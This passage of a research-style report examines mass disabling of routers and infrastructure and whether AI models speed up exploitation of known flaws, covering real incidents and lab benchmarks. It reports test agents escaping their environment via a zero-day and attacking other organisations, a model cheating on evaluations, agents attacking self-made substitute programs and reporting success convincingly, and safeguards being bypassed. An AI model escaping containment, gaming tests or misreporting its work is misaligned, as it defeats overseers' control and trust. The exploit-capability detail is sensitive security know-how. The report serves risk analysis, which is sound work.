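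The revision also changes how to interpret the best-known statistic about the event, that 49% of the provider's modems vanished within 72 hours. That figure counts modems that disappeared from public scans, including any that the provider itself had made unreachable. ActionTec routers made up only about 19% of the devices visible on 24 October.

Lumen could not determine how the attacker got in. It found no CVE records for the two ActionTec models that customers had complained about, and inferred that the attacker had probably used weak passwords or an exposed management page. The missing records are weak evidence against a software flaw, because the emulator tests by Tay and colleagues showed that public lists omit many vulnerable models. Another possible route is the provider's management system, which would explain why the damage was limited to one network.

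Lumen found Chalubo, a widely available program for controlling hijacked devices, on servers that routers in the affected network had contacted, but it never recovered the part of the malware that disabled the routers. In one month that autumn, more than 330,000 IP addresses worldwide were in contact with Chalubo's control servers for at least two days. Only one of about 45 Chalubo control panels was involved in the destruction, so most of the program's operators evidently wanted working devices, as other botnet operators do.

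Lumen is highly confident that someone caused the outage deliberately. One of its reasons was that a manufacturer's faulty update would normally affect only that manufacturer's models. This argument is weaker now that Lumen thinks the outage mainly affected ActionTec routers, since a bad update for one provider's ActionTec routers could produce the same pattern. The timing is stronger evidence of an attack, because one of the malware files appears to date from the day the failures began. Still, the attacker may have been trying to hijack the routers and ruined them by mistake, a possibility heise online also raised.

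The routers showed a steady red light, and resetting them did not help. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that customers on Reddit said Windstream was making them exchange their routers because a remote repair did not seem possible. Windstream declined to comment to heise online, and there is no public record of how long it took to reconnect everyone. Lumen warned that the outage may have cut residents off from emergency services, farmers from crop monitoring during the harvest, and health workers from patients' records. These consequences are plausible in a rural area, but Lumen did not document individual cases.

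### Sabotage at Polish energy sites, December 2025

On 29 December 2025 an attacker damaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland and attacked a manufacturer and two plants that supply heat and electricity. The attack disabled far fewer devices than the router outages, but investigators have documented it much better. CERT Polska, a national team that responds to cyberattacks, found in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that each farm had a firewall that also provided remote login for staff. The login service was open to the internet and required only a password.

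The attacker reset the firewalls to their factory settings, which erased much of the evidence, and the investigators could not establish how the attacker first got past them. Some of the firewalls had previously had known flaws, in some cases for long periods, including flaws that let an outsider run programs on them. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password could have opened many firewalls.

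Once inside, the attacker mostly used default passwords to disable the controllers that let the grid operator monitor and control each site. The attack also disabled protective relays, operators' computers and devices that connect older equipment to the network. Some controllers could check that new firmware was genuine, but nobody had switched this check on. The grid operator lost contact with the sites, but they kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska, even the loss of all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

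The destruction was at least partly automated. At each site, the attack went through the devices in order of network address, and if it failed on one, it did not continue to the next in that part of the network. An attacker with a more adaptable program might have disabled more equipment. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of one destructive script, but the attacker used that script at the manufacturing company, not on the wind farms' controllers.

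Security software blocked the destructive program at the larger heat plant, which serves nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs how the attacker reached the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attacker went from a wind farm's firewall to a cellular router, then through the grid operator's private mobile network to a controller that still had its default password. The controller was not exposed to the public internet, so an internet-wide scan would not have found it.

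At about seven in the morning, the attack stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at this plant. Staff began restoring the controllers from backups about half an hour later, while the attacker was still in the network. Customers did not lose heat or power. The plant at first blamed a contractor's mistake. It recovered quickly because it had staff on site and saved copies of the controllers' programs, which few households have for their routers.

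The attacker's infrastructure overlapped with that of a hacking group that Cisco calls Static Tundra, which has long been interested in energy companies. CERT Polska knew of no earlier destructive attack publicly attributed to this group. If the group did carry out this attack, then other groups known to use devices only for access may also destroy them later.

### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

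On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled more machines than any verified attack on routers has. The update crashed Windows computers, many of which crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

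CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, during which an average of about 1,800 computers received it each second. That is 18 times the rate in the earlier example of an attack from a central point. The update needed no scanning, fingerprinting or exploit, because the computers already accepted whatever CrowdStrike sent. An attacker who gained control of such an update channel would meet the first three conditions for mass failure at once.

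Recovery was fast for an outage of this size. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of the affected computers were back online by 25 July. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand but rarely had to replace hardware, and most of the computers belonged to organisations with technical staff.

### One operator, few models and slow replacement

| Case | Out of service | Speed | Way in | Recovery | Known unpatched flaw |
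|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, 2016 | Up to 900,000 customers, some only partly | About a day | None, since the hijacking failed | Restart and new firmware, over several days | The attack used one, but the failed routers did not have it |
| BrickerBot, 2016–17 | 10 million devices claimed, unverified | Over a year | Hard-coded passwords, perhaps also flaws | Repair or replacement | Possible |
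| Sierra Tel, 2017 | Thousands of customers | Days | An open port on one modem model | Reinstallation or replacement, nearly two weeks | Possible |
| Silex, 2019 | About 4,000 devices, source unclear | Hours to days | Default passwords | Reinstallation or replacement | No |
| Viasat, 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems | Mostly within 45 minutes | Misconfigured VPN, then the management system | Remote repair or replacement, over weeks | No, by Viasat's account |
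| Windstream, 2023 | Hundreds of thousands of routers | Up to 72 hours | Unknown | Replacement, duration unknown | Unknown |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes | Trusted update, by accident | Mostly repair by hand, within a week | No |
| Poland, 2025 | Equipment at more than 30 energy sites | One day | Firewall logins, then default passwords | Quick at one heat plant, otherwise unreported | Possible at the firewalls |

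The outages at Deutsche Telekom, Viasat and Windstream each affected a single provider's customers, and only a few device models seem to have failed. This fits the models of correlated failure, but it also means the outages don't show whether an attacker could disable equipment from dozens of makers at once.

The Viasat attacker used the company's central management system to disable modems across Europe. Deutsche Telekom recovered partly by sending new firmware to customers' devices through its own system, without visiting them. Remote repair works only while a device can still connect. Once it can't, someone has to repair or replace it by hand, and each customer's outage lasts until that happens.

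At Viasat's average of almost 900 modems a day, replacing 200,000 routers would take more than seven months. A large provider could probably ship them faster, but Sierra Tel ran out of replacements after only 1,500. If routers failed across many providers, those providers would all be ordering from the same few manufacturers at once.

Outdated routers that people bought for themselves have no shared management system, so an attacker would need many exploits to disable them, whereas Viasat's attacker needed only one set of commands. But no company would be responsible for replacing them, and owners would first have to work out that their router had failed, not the provider's network.

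### Whether attackers used known flaws

Only the Deutsche Telekom attack clearly involved a known flaw, and the routers that failed did not have it. An attack on a known flaw may have worked at Sierra Tel. Zyxel made Sierra Tel's modems and also the model whose flaw Mirai was exploiting five months earlier. A reader commented on the local news report that Sierra Tel's modems had been known to be vulnerable for more than five months. Neither point proves which flaw the attacker used. BrickerBot's author referred to a "colossally dangerous" public flaw that let outsiders send commands to devices, but nobody has verified how many devices, if any, BrickerBot disabled through this flaw.

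VPNFilter's operators probably relied on known flaws, but they never disabled devices on a large scale. The attacker who disabled tens of thousands of Viasat modems apparently did not use a known flaw. No documented attack has used known flaws to disable that many devices, even though capable groups have had the means since at least 2018. This suggests that few attackers have wanted to, but it is weak evidence about what a government would do in a war.

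Replacing every outdated device would not have prevented the Viasat attack, because the modems were carrying out valid commands from their operator's management system. Modems with the latest firmware would probably have done the same.

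## Laboratory tests of AI on known flaws

An attacker who wanted to disable equipment from dozens of makers would need many more exploits than past botnet operators had. Researchers have tested in closed laboratories whether AI can write them. The best models can turn many published flaws in browsers and operating systems into working exploits within hours. Results on routers and cameras range from near-perfect to very poor, depending largely on how much work the researchers did in advance.

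### From a description to an exploit

In a 2024 experiment, Fang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the public descriptions of a small set of known flaws, and it exploited 87% of them. Newer models had lower success rates in two much larger tests in 2025, so the 87% rate was probably due largely to the choice of flaws.

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, tested CVE-GENIE, a system of cooperating AI agents. Starting from a flaw's CVE record, the system collects public information about the flaw, rebuilds the vulnerable version of the software, writes an exploit, and writes a separate program to check that the exploit works. Some of its agents review the others' work at each stage and send back poor work. The researchers ran it on 841 flaws published after its main models' training data ended, and it reproduced 428 of them (51%), at an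 average cost of $2.77 per flaw.

More than half of the 428 flaws had no published proof of concept for the system to copy. In an earlier project that Ullah and colleagues cite, 43 people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or about ten hours per flaw.

The system around the model mattered as much as the model. A single agent with the same tools reproduced none of 15 flaws that CVE-GENIE reproduced reliably. Without its AI critics, CVE-GENIE reproduced eight of them and reported more false successes. The researchers checked only 50 of the successful cases by hand, so the 51% figure depends on how well the critics and automatic checks recognise a real success.

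CVE-GENIE needs a program's source code, and router makers rarely publish all of theirs. Even among open-source programs, it reproduced only 11 of 27 flaws in embedded and networking software, the kind closest to router firmware, compared with 163 of 224 in libraries and frameworks.

Agents did worse in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025). The researchers gave them the source code and descriptions of 80 flaws in web applications, with limits of an hour and $5 per attempt. Of the nine combinations of agent and model tested, the best reproduced 22.5% of the flaws within three tries, and none reproduced more than 13.8% on the first try.

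The agents did fairly well on flaws in self-contained libraries, where the best combination succeeded 63% of the time. They failed on complex services that need a database, a login and several programs running together. For one common type of database flaw, the success rate was zero. Even when told exactly where each flaw was, the best combination triggered only 21% of the flaws, though its exploit programs ran without errors for 70%.

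Much of the difficulty in both studies was rebuilding the target. An attacker's real target is already running on the internet, but without a copy to practise on, the attacker has to experiment on strangers' devices and risk discovery.

### From a fix to an exploit

A published fix can reveal more about a flaw than a description does, because comparing the software before and after the fix shows what changed. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) reported how well Anthropic's models could work from such fixes with their safeguards switched off.

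The first test used 18 fixes for the Firefox browser engine that runs websites' code. Each model received the changed code, the flaw's severity rating and working copies from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It then turned eight of them into exploits that could run an attacker's code outside the engine's restrictions. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours.

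Weaker models fell behind mainly at the second stage. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 proofs of concept but only two exploits, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one exploit each. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. Across 50 attempts at each flaw, it produced a proof of concept every time for seven of the 18, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

The second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code for it, so the test was closer to studying a router's firmware. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws, all within six hours and for about $2,200. It built full exploits for eight, for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model completed one, although Opus 4.8 triggered 15 of the flaws and came close several times.

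Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Defenders who use such ratings to decide what to fix first may therefore be relying on estimates of what human experts can do.

The times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw and assume that an attacker works on every flaw at once. They are still very short by past standards. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's speed advantage, since real attackers may have had reasons to wait.

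Xiao and colleagues say they did not test three parts of a real attack: finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. They tested Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, and an attacker would need more than these exploits to take over a computer through the full browser. The Windows flaws help only someone who already has limited access to the machine. None of the targets was a router or camera.

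The researchers expect connected devices to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper, because owners and makers are slow to fix the devices. That seems right for supported devices, but a model past end of life gets no fix for an attacker to study. The attacker could instead study a fix for a newer model that shares its code.

The cost of Windows exploits is also hard to apply to routers. One Windows exploit can work on a vast number of computers, whereas a router exploit may work on only a few models. At $2,000 each, exploits for 500 models would cost $1 million, which a government could easily afford but most criminals could not. At CVE-GENIE's cost of $2.77 each, the same 500 exploits would cost less than $1,400.

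Many router flaws are probably relatively easy to exploit, such as the 28 that Tay and colleagues chose because an average programmer could exploit them in less than a day. AI would mainly save an attacker time on flaws like these, but on harder ones it could replace expertise the attacker lacks.

### Two tests on connected devices

In *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents attack a virtual router deliberately filled with security flaws for teaching. One agent scanned the router and planned the attacks, and the other carried them out. Both used a version of ChatGPT 5.1. The researchers ran ten attacks 20 times each, and 189 of the 200 trials succeeded. The slowest kind of attack took less than two and a half minutes on average. The agents also succeeded in 58 of 60 trials on a second training system.

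The conditions were very favourable to the agents. The researchers gave them the router's address, network access to it and a searchable collection of public exploit scripts, and each weakness was certain to be present. Most of the ten attacks relied on poor passwords, exposed services or careless design, so the experiment mostly tested the agents' ability to carry out known attacks and only slightly their ability to write exploits.

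The researchers classed one of the ten attacks as exploiting an outdated component, which makes it the most relevant to N-days. The attack stopped the service that looks up internet addresses until someone restarted it. It succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, which tied for the lowest success rate among the ten. The model refused to help in three of the four failures, so a model without safeguards against such requests might have succeeded more often.

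The agents may also have been recalling some answers. The training system and its exercises are public, and one model output in the paper justifies a choice by referring to the system's own exercise. Real routers don't come with published exercises, though many have public write-ups of their flaws.

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents much less help. For each of 30 real flaws in routers, cameras and similar products, the agent received only a CVE number. It had to research the flaw, download the right firmware, unpack it, find the faulty program, get that program running in an emulator and trigger the flaw. Five models tried each flaw three times, for a total of 450 runs.

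The agents were good at research and moderately good at obtaining and analysing firmware, but poor at getting it to run. In each model's best of three runs on each flaw, they averaged 13.9 points out of 15 for gathering information and only 3.7 out of 20 for running the firmware. They averaged 2.8 out of 20 for triggering the flaw, and earned most of those points by writing exploits that never reached a real target.

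In 204 runs (45.3%), the agent gave up on the real firmware, wrote its own program with a similar flaw, and attacked that instead. The resulting reports were often detailed and convincing but did not show that the real device could be attacked. For one flaw, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable. In the remaining run, it tried the maker's website and found the firmware there.

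Only 16 of the 450 runs triggered the flaw in real firmware. These runs covered five of the 30 flaws, and most avoided the hardest part of the task. Six involved a device with the same type of processor as the test computer, so the agent did not need an emulator. Another six used the manufacturer's virtual-machine edition of a router operating system. The remaining four, all by the open-weight model GLM-5.2, ran the original router programs in an emulator.

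The paper gives an average cost of $0.89 per run, but two of the five models were free to use. The total recorded cost was about $329 for 16 successes, or about $21 each, which is still very little.

The exact success rate is uncertain because the paper gives two different counts of runs that failed because of technical faults, such as an error from a model's provider. Its analysis of failures lists 15, while its cost analysis lists 81. Leaving out the 81 runs would raise the success rate only slightly, from 3.6% to 4.3%.

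### Why the results differ so much

Swinea and colleagues gave their agents a running target and ready-made exploits, so the agents began roughly where those in *ReproBench* usually failed. The agents' 94.5% success rate is therefore compatible with the 3.6% in *ReproBench*.

| Experiment | What the AI received | Was the target already running? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | CVE record and source code | No | 428 of 841 flaws |
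| Liu and colleagues | Description and source code | No | 18 of 80 flaws, at best |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Fix and copies from before and after it | Yes | 8 of 18 flaws |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Copies from before and after the fix, and Microsoft's notice | Yes | 8 of 21 flaws |
| Swinea and colleagues | Network access and public exploit scripts | Yes | 189 of 200 trials |
| He and colleagues | CVE number | No | 16 of 450 runs, covering 5 of 30 flaws |

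*ReproBench* is closer to real conditions for an attacker who wants exploits for many different products, because it used firmware from real products, with its unusual file formats, encryption and missing settings. Success on one training router can't show how an agent would cope with that variety.

But *ReproBench* is harder than real life in one important way, because an attacker can buy a second-hand router and test exploits on it instead of using an emulator. This is practical for a few popular models but slow and expensive for hundreds. The low score for running firmware therefore matters most for an attack on many makers' devices at once, and much less for one on a single provider's standard router.

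The score may also rise quickly with better tools. In *FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026), purpose-built agents got web services running for 52% of 10,033 firmware images, compared with 5% for a general coding agent.

In other ways *ReproBench* was easier than a real attack. The researchers picked flaws with plenty of public information, often including exploit code, in devices whose firmware they could obtain. They also needed only one vulnerable version of each product, whereas an attacker must handle whatever versions owners have installed.

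None of the five models was as capable as Mythos Preview, so a test with current models would probably give better results. Still, He and colleagues found that persistence mattered more than general ability. GPT-5.5 averaged only four minutes per run, often because it gave up early, while GLM-5.2 averaged 25 minutes and had the most successes. Telling the models to keep trying might therefore help, but the study didn't test this.

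None of these studies tested agents on a large collection of physical routers with mixed firmware versions and no ready-made exploits. Such an experiment would settle most of these questions.

### How soon open-weight models follow

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users who make them. It can't do either with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run. The time open-weight models take to match those run on company servers determines how long defenders have before a new ability is available to almost everyone.

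Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

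The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In a later evaluation, CAISI found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), researchers at NIST and two universities, reported in their review *SoK* that it built exploits for browser flaws at a rate close to that of Mythos Preview. Few other models could build such exploits at all in the spring.

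The same review gives a longer average delay of about eight months across twelve security tests since 2024. In finding and confirming flaws in real software, open-weight systems took about 10 months to match the first system that worked unaided with mostly correct results, and almost 14 months to match the first that was as accurate as an expert.

The short estimates compare models' scores by release date. The long ones measure the time from the first demonstration by any system to the first published demonstration with an open-weight model, so they include the time it took someone to build the surrounding software and report the result. A determined attacker could move faster. The recent comparisons suggest a delay of less than a year, possibly only four months.

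Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in describing open-weight models as dangerous, but Lbath and colleagues cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time.

In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Stronger safeguards would help only to a degree, because people can modify a model they have downloaded. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control this, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Defenders also benefit from this freedom. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests.

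The evaluation company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete multi-stage attacks but reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Such cheating could inflate a model's score and make it look more useful to an attacker than it is, because an exploit has to work on a real device.

Open-weight models may lag little, if at all, behind closed ones in work on connected devices. In *ReproBench*, the open-weight GLM-5.2 reproduced five of the 30 flaws, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reproduced one each. Anthropic had stronger models than Sonnet 4.6, so this doesn't show that open-weight models lead the field. But an attacker studying router firmware in mid-2026 would have lost little by using an open-weight model.

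### From one exploit to thousands of devices

A laboratory exploit only has to work on one known version of the software. Tay and colleagues got firmware running for an average of about six versions per model. An exploit for one version may fail on the next, even when both have the same flaw. AI could adapt it with little effort if the attacker had both versions to test, but the attacker would need to get more firmware running or obtain more physical devices.

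The attacker would then need to know which version each target has. The agents in *VEXAIoT* could see the names and versions of the services they attacked. Many real devices reveal neither, so even an attacker with a perfect set of exploits would have to guess which one to use or try several on each device.

Wrong guesses could still cause damage. In the Windows test, Mythos Preview could crash the system through 18 flaws but take full control through only eight. Opus 4.8 could crash it through 15 but could not take full control through any. If routers are similar, AI will find it much easier to cause crashes than to gain the control that bricking would usually require. Many devices might then fail but recover after a restart, like most of the routers that failed in the 2016 Deutsche Telekom outage. None of these experiments tried to disable a device permanently.

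Using an AI agent on every device would be slow. The attacks in *VEXAIoT* took about 51 seconds on average, so one agent would need about 590 days to attack a million devices once each, and a thousand agents working in parallel would need about 14 hours. An attacker could instead use AI to write each exploit once and then deliver it with ordinary software, which past botnets have used to infect hundreds of thousands of devices.

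The botnet record therefore provides some evidence on target discovery and delivery, which Xiao and colleagues did not test. That evidence is limited because those botnets used at most several dozen exploits. An operation with hundreds would have to match each one to the right devices, notice when one stopped working and replace servers that defenders had blocked. None of these experiments tested whether AI agents could do this for days without help.

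The laboratories also had no defenders. In *VEXAIoT*, an agent could fail, change its approach and try again without anyone noticing. An agent attacking a single home router could do almost the same, since few owners monitor their routers. But an attack on thousands of routers would also reach decoys and monitored networks, where repeated failures could reveal it while the agents were still learning which exploits worked.

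## AI in real attacks, and whether exploitation has become faster

By early 2026, attackers were using commercial AI models to break into firewalls and build botnets. The models planned attacks and wrote much of the software, but in the best-documented cases attackers still got into devices through weak passwords. Statistics on known flaws don't clearly show that attacks now start sooner after a flaw is published, but those statistics cover home routers poorly.

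### Firewalls taken over with commercial AI

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker used commercial AI services to take over more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the attacker as probably a Russian-speaking person or small group, motivated by money and with low to medium skill.

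AWS saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls. The attacker looked for management pages open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. The firewalls required only a password, so one correct guess was enough to get in. The campaign therefore provides evidence about weak passwords but little about N-days.

The attacker used AI for much of the other work, with models from at least two companies. One model wrote tools and drew up attack plans that included time estimates and expected success rates. The attacker used another for help inside particular networks, and once gave it a victim's full network layout and working logins. AI-written programs sorted the settings copied from the firewalls. These settings contained more passwords and maps of the networks behind the firewalls. In several organisations the attacker then copied the central database of users' logins and targeted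 the backup servers, which is often a step towards ransomware.

The attacker tried to exploit known flaws mainly at this later stage, and mostly failed. The attacker's notes mention CVE records for various other products and describe repeated failures. Owners had patched the service or closed the port, or were running a version that the flaw did not affect. In the notes on one victim, the attacker admitted that the victim's key systems were "well-protected". According to AWS, the models gave technically accurate instructions, but the attacker could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan, or repair an exploit that failed. The attacker then moved on to easier targets.

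That is good news for people who install updates, but less so for owners of devices past end of life, because attackers who give up on patched equipment will tend to move on to easier targets like theirs.

AWS thinks an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. This is plausible for the work inside victims' networks but less plausible for the break-ins. The Carna botnet reached 420,000 devices through weak passwords in 2012, whereas this attacker averaged about 15 firewalls a day. The harm may still have been large, because a company's firewall is worth far more to a criminal than a home router.

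Investigators know this much only because the attacker left plans, source code and victims' data on a server that anyone could access. Careful attackers leave less evidence, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

### A botnet written largely by a language model

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained the complete source code of a botnet called TuxBot v3 Evolution and published its analysis in July 2026. The developer had relied heavily on a language model and left the model's reasoning in the files, including remarks about what "the user" wanted. Nearly every file of the program that runs on infected devices began with a warning that the code was only for education and authorised research.

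The researchers judged that about 70% of TuxBot worked, which was enough for a conventional botnet. It could scan for devices, try 1,496 username and password combinations, survive a restart, remove rival malware, take encrypted commands and flood targets with traffic. It also had a control panel for paying customers. The developer, who may have worked alone, had built it for 17 kinds of processor, compared with nine for Carna.

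TuxBot contained code to exploit known flaws in more than 30 families of connected devices, but none of the three systems that held this code ran. The rest of the program never called one of them, and mismatches between components disabled the other two. A separate scanner did send out an exploit, but that exploit directed victims to a server that no longer supplied the malware. Apart from passwords, the only working way in was a debugging service that some Android devices leave open.

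Unit 42 traced most of these bugs to correct-looking code that the language model wrote and the developer did not check. In one file, for example, the model's comments named a strong method for protecting the panel's passwords, but the code used a different one. A short manual review would have caught such mistakes.

TuxBot's failure is weak evidence that AI can't produce working exploits, because the researchers repaired several broken features with a few prompts to a language model. The version they studied was still in development, and its code did not quite match the live control server, so the operators may already have a better version. Six new samples turned up in April 2026. Unit 42 did not report how many devices TuxBot had infected.

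Even a repaired TuxBot would have done little that was new. The developer saved labour by using AI to convert existing exploits to TuxBot's format, but these would have given the botnet more ways into devices that other attackers could already exploit. The recovered version spread in much the same way as Mirai did in 2016.

### A language model that helps to run a botnet

*ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026 by Joe Security, a company that sells malware-analysis tools, describes a botnet that queries a language model while it runs. The controlling machine collects information about itself and the botnet and sends it to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that did best in *ReproBench*. The controlling machine then turns parts of the reply into a list of proposed actions, such as running a command or changing a file.

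The operator has to approve actions with serious effects, but some minor ones, such as keeping logs, happen automatically. Infected devices don't run the model, so they can be small and cheap. The controller reaches the model through a service from the chip maker Nvidia, which could presumably cut off access. An operator with suitable hardware could avoid this by running the model privately.

The laboratory tests did not establish whether AI can manage a large operation for days without help. ToxNetV2 is relevant to that question, but its design still depends on a person, and an analysis of the program can't show whether the model's advice was any good.

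However, agents have attacked real systems without human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exploited an unknown flaw (a zero-day) to get out of their test environment. According to Lbath and colleagues, they then spent days to weeks finding and exploiting zero-days in other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face. Hugging Face and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, confirmed this independently. The incident is much stronger evidence of what AI can do outside a laboratory than any known criminal use of it. But the agents exploited zero-days rather than known flaws, and the incident doesn't show how such agents would cope with thousands of different routers.

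Criminals have used agents as well. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 report that AI agents broke into hundreds of online shops for about $25 each. They found no source that attributes a measurable share of all break-ins to such agents.

### MikroTrick

In September 2026, attackers were exploiting router flaws that defenders had found with AI. CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) describes six flaws in RouterOS, the firmware of MikroTik's routers. An attacker can combine two of them to take full control of a router without a valid login if its remote-login service is open to the internet. CERT Polska named this combination MikroTrick. Another flaw lets an outsider force a router to restart, which would cause a temporary outage.

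The CERT Polska team used two OpenAI models as agents in an isolated laboratory. The agents set up and reset test machines, compared firmware versions, studied program code and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. People chose where to look, checked every suspected flaw on a real RouterOS system and judged how serious each one was. CERT Polska says the models greatly sped up the analysis, but preparing the laboratory and verifying the results took the most work.

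The successful attacks go back to at least 2 September, three days before CERT Polska (2026) published the CVE records. MikroTik had released fixes by the time of publication. Outsiders had worked out some of the flaws by comparing the old and new firmware, so CERT Polska brought its announcement forward.

Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers learned of the flaws. CERT Polska doesn't give the fixes' release date. If the fixes were available by 2 September, the attackers could have studied them to find the flaws, as AI models did in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. If the attacks began before the fixes came out, MikroTrick was a zero-day attack at first, and the attackers must have found the flaws independently or learned of them through a leak. CERT Polska reports no sign that the attackers used AI, but an outsider would have trouble detecting such use.

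Different people may now be more likely to find the same flaw independently. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks of one another. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. If AI leads several people to the same flaws, a maker has less time to prepare a fix in private.

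Nobody has published a count of MikroTrick's victims. Help Net Security's *Hackers exploit RouterOS flaws to hijack MikroTik devices without authentication* (2026) cites a Shadowserver Foundation scan that found at least 122,500 MikroTik devices with the remote-login service reachable on 5 September. Shadowserver did not check whether the devices had the flaws, so the figure is a rough guide to how many the attackers could try. MikroTik said that most configurations were not at risk and that home users faced no immediate danger.

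The known details of the method resemble an ordinary hijacking. All the successful attacks that CERT Polska had confirmed came from a single internet address, so the attackers probably worked from a central point rather than using a worm. They created an administrator account on the routers, which suggests that they wanted to keep using them.

MikroTik's customers could install a fix, although CERT Polska notes that MikroTik's first fix for another of the six flaws was incomplete and the company had to issue a second. Publishing similar flaws in a router past end of life would help attackers just as much, but owners could only disconnect the router or close the exposed service.

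### More than twice as many published flaws

AI's effect on the number of known flaws is easier to see than its effect on attacks. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical, the two most serious grades, was 46% in 2025 and 56% from July to October 2026.

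The researchers can't say how much of this increase AI caused. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, but most list no tool at all. Two other changes suggest that AI contributed. The number of records that companies and software projects issued for their own products rose 2.8-fold, after years of growing no more than 1.3-fold. People with no earlier credit for finding a flaw received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025.

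Serious flaws that are at least ten years old are also coming to light more often. Among flaws whose age is known, these were found 6 to 11 times as often in the third quarter of 2026 and October as in 2025. Many of them are in Linux, which runs most routers. Some probably exist in devices that will never receive a fix, but not all of them do, because router makers leave out large parts of Linux.

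### Whether attacks start sooner

Lbath and colleagues found no comparable change in the timing of attacks. They used the catalogue in which CISA lists a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. The median time from a CVE record to a listing was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. CISA listed between 24% and 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of their CVE records. Neither figure showed a trend. Public exploit code appeared later in 2026, a median of five days after the CVE record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

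This median can miss faster exploitation because it includes only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their record. Suppose CISA lists five flaws after 1, 3, 5, 200 and 400 days. Only the first three count, and their median is 3 days. If attackers then exploit the last two sooner, and CISA lists them after 50 and 80 days, all five count and the median rises to 5 days. The median would therefore reflect faster attacks on flaws that attackers already exploit quickly, but not on the rest. It also depends on when CISA lists a flaw, which may be some time after the first attack.

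In 2018 and 2019, according to Mandiant, investigators first saw attackers exploit a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. By 2023 the average was down to 5 days, and Mandiant estimates it at minus 7 for 2025. The negative figure means that, on average, the first attack came before the patch. Attackers must therefore have exploited some flaws as zero-days, and a few very early attacks can lower the average a lot. For example, if attackers exploit four flaws five days after the patch and a fifth 55 days before it, the average is minus 7, even though they exploited the already patched flaws no faster than the 2023 average.

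AI is also unlikely to explain most of the fall. Mandiant's average dropped by 70 days, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software, as Lbath and colleagues point out.

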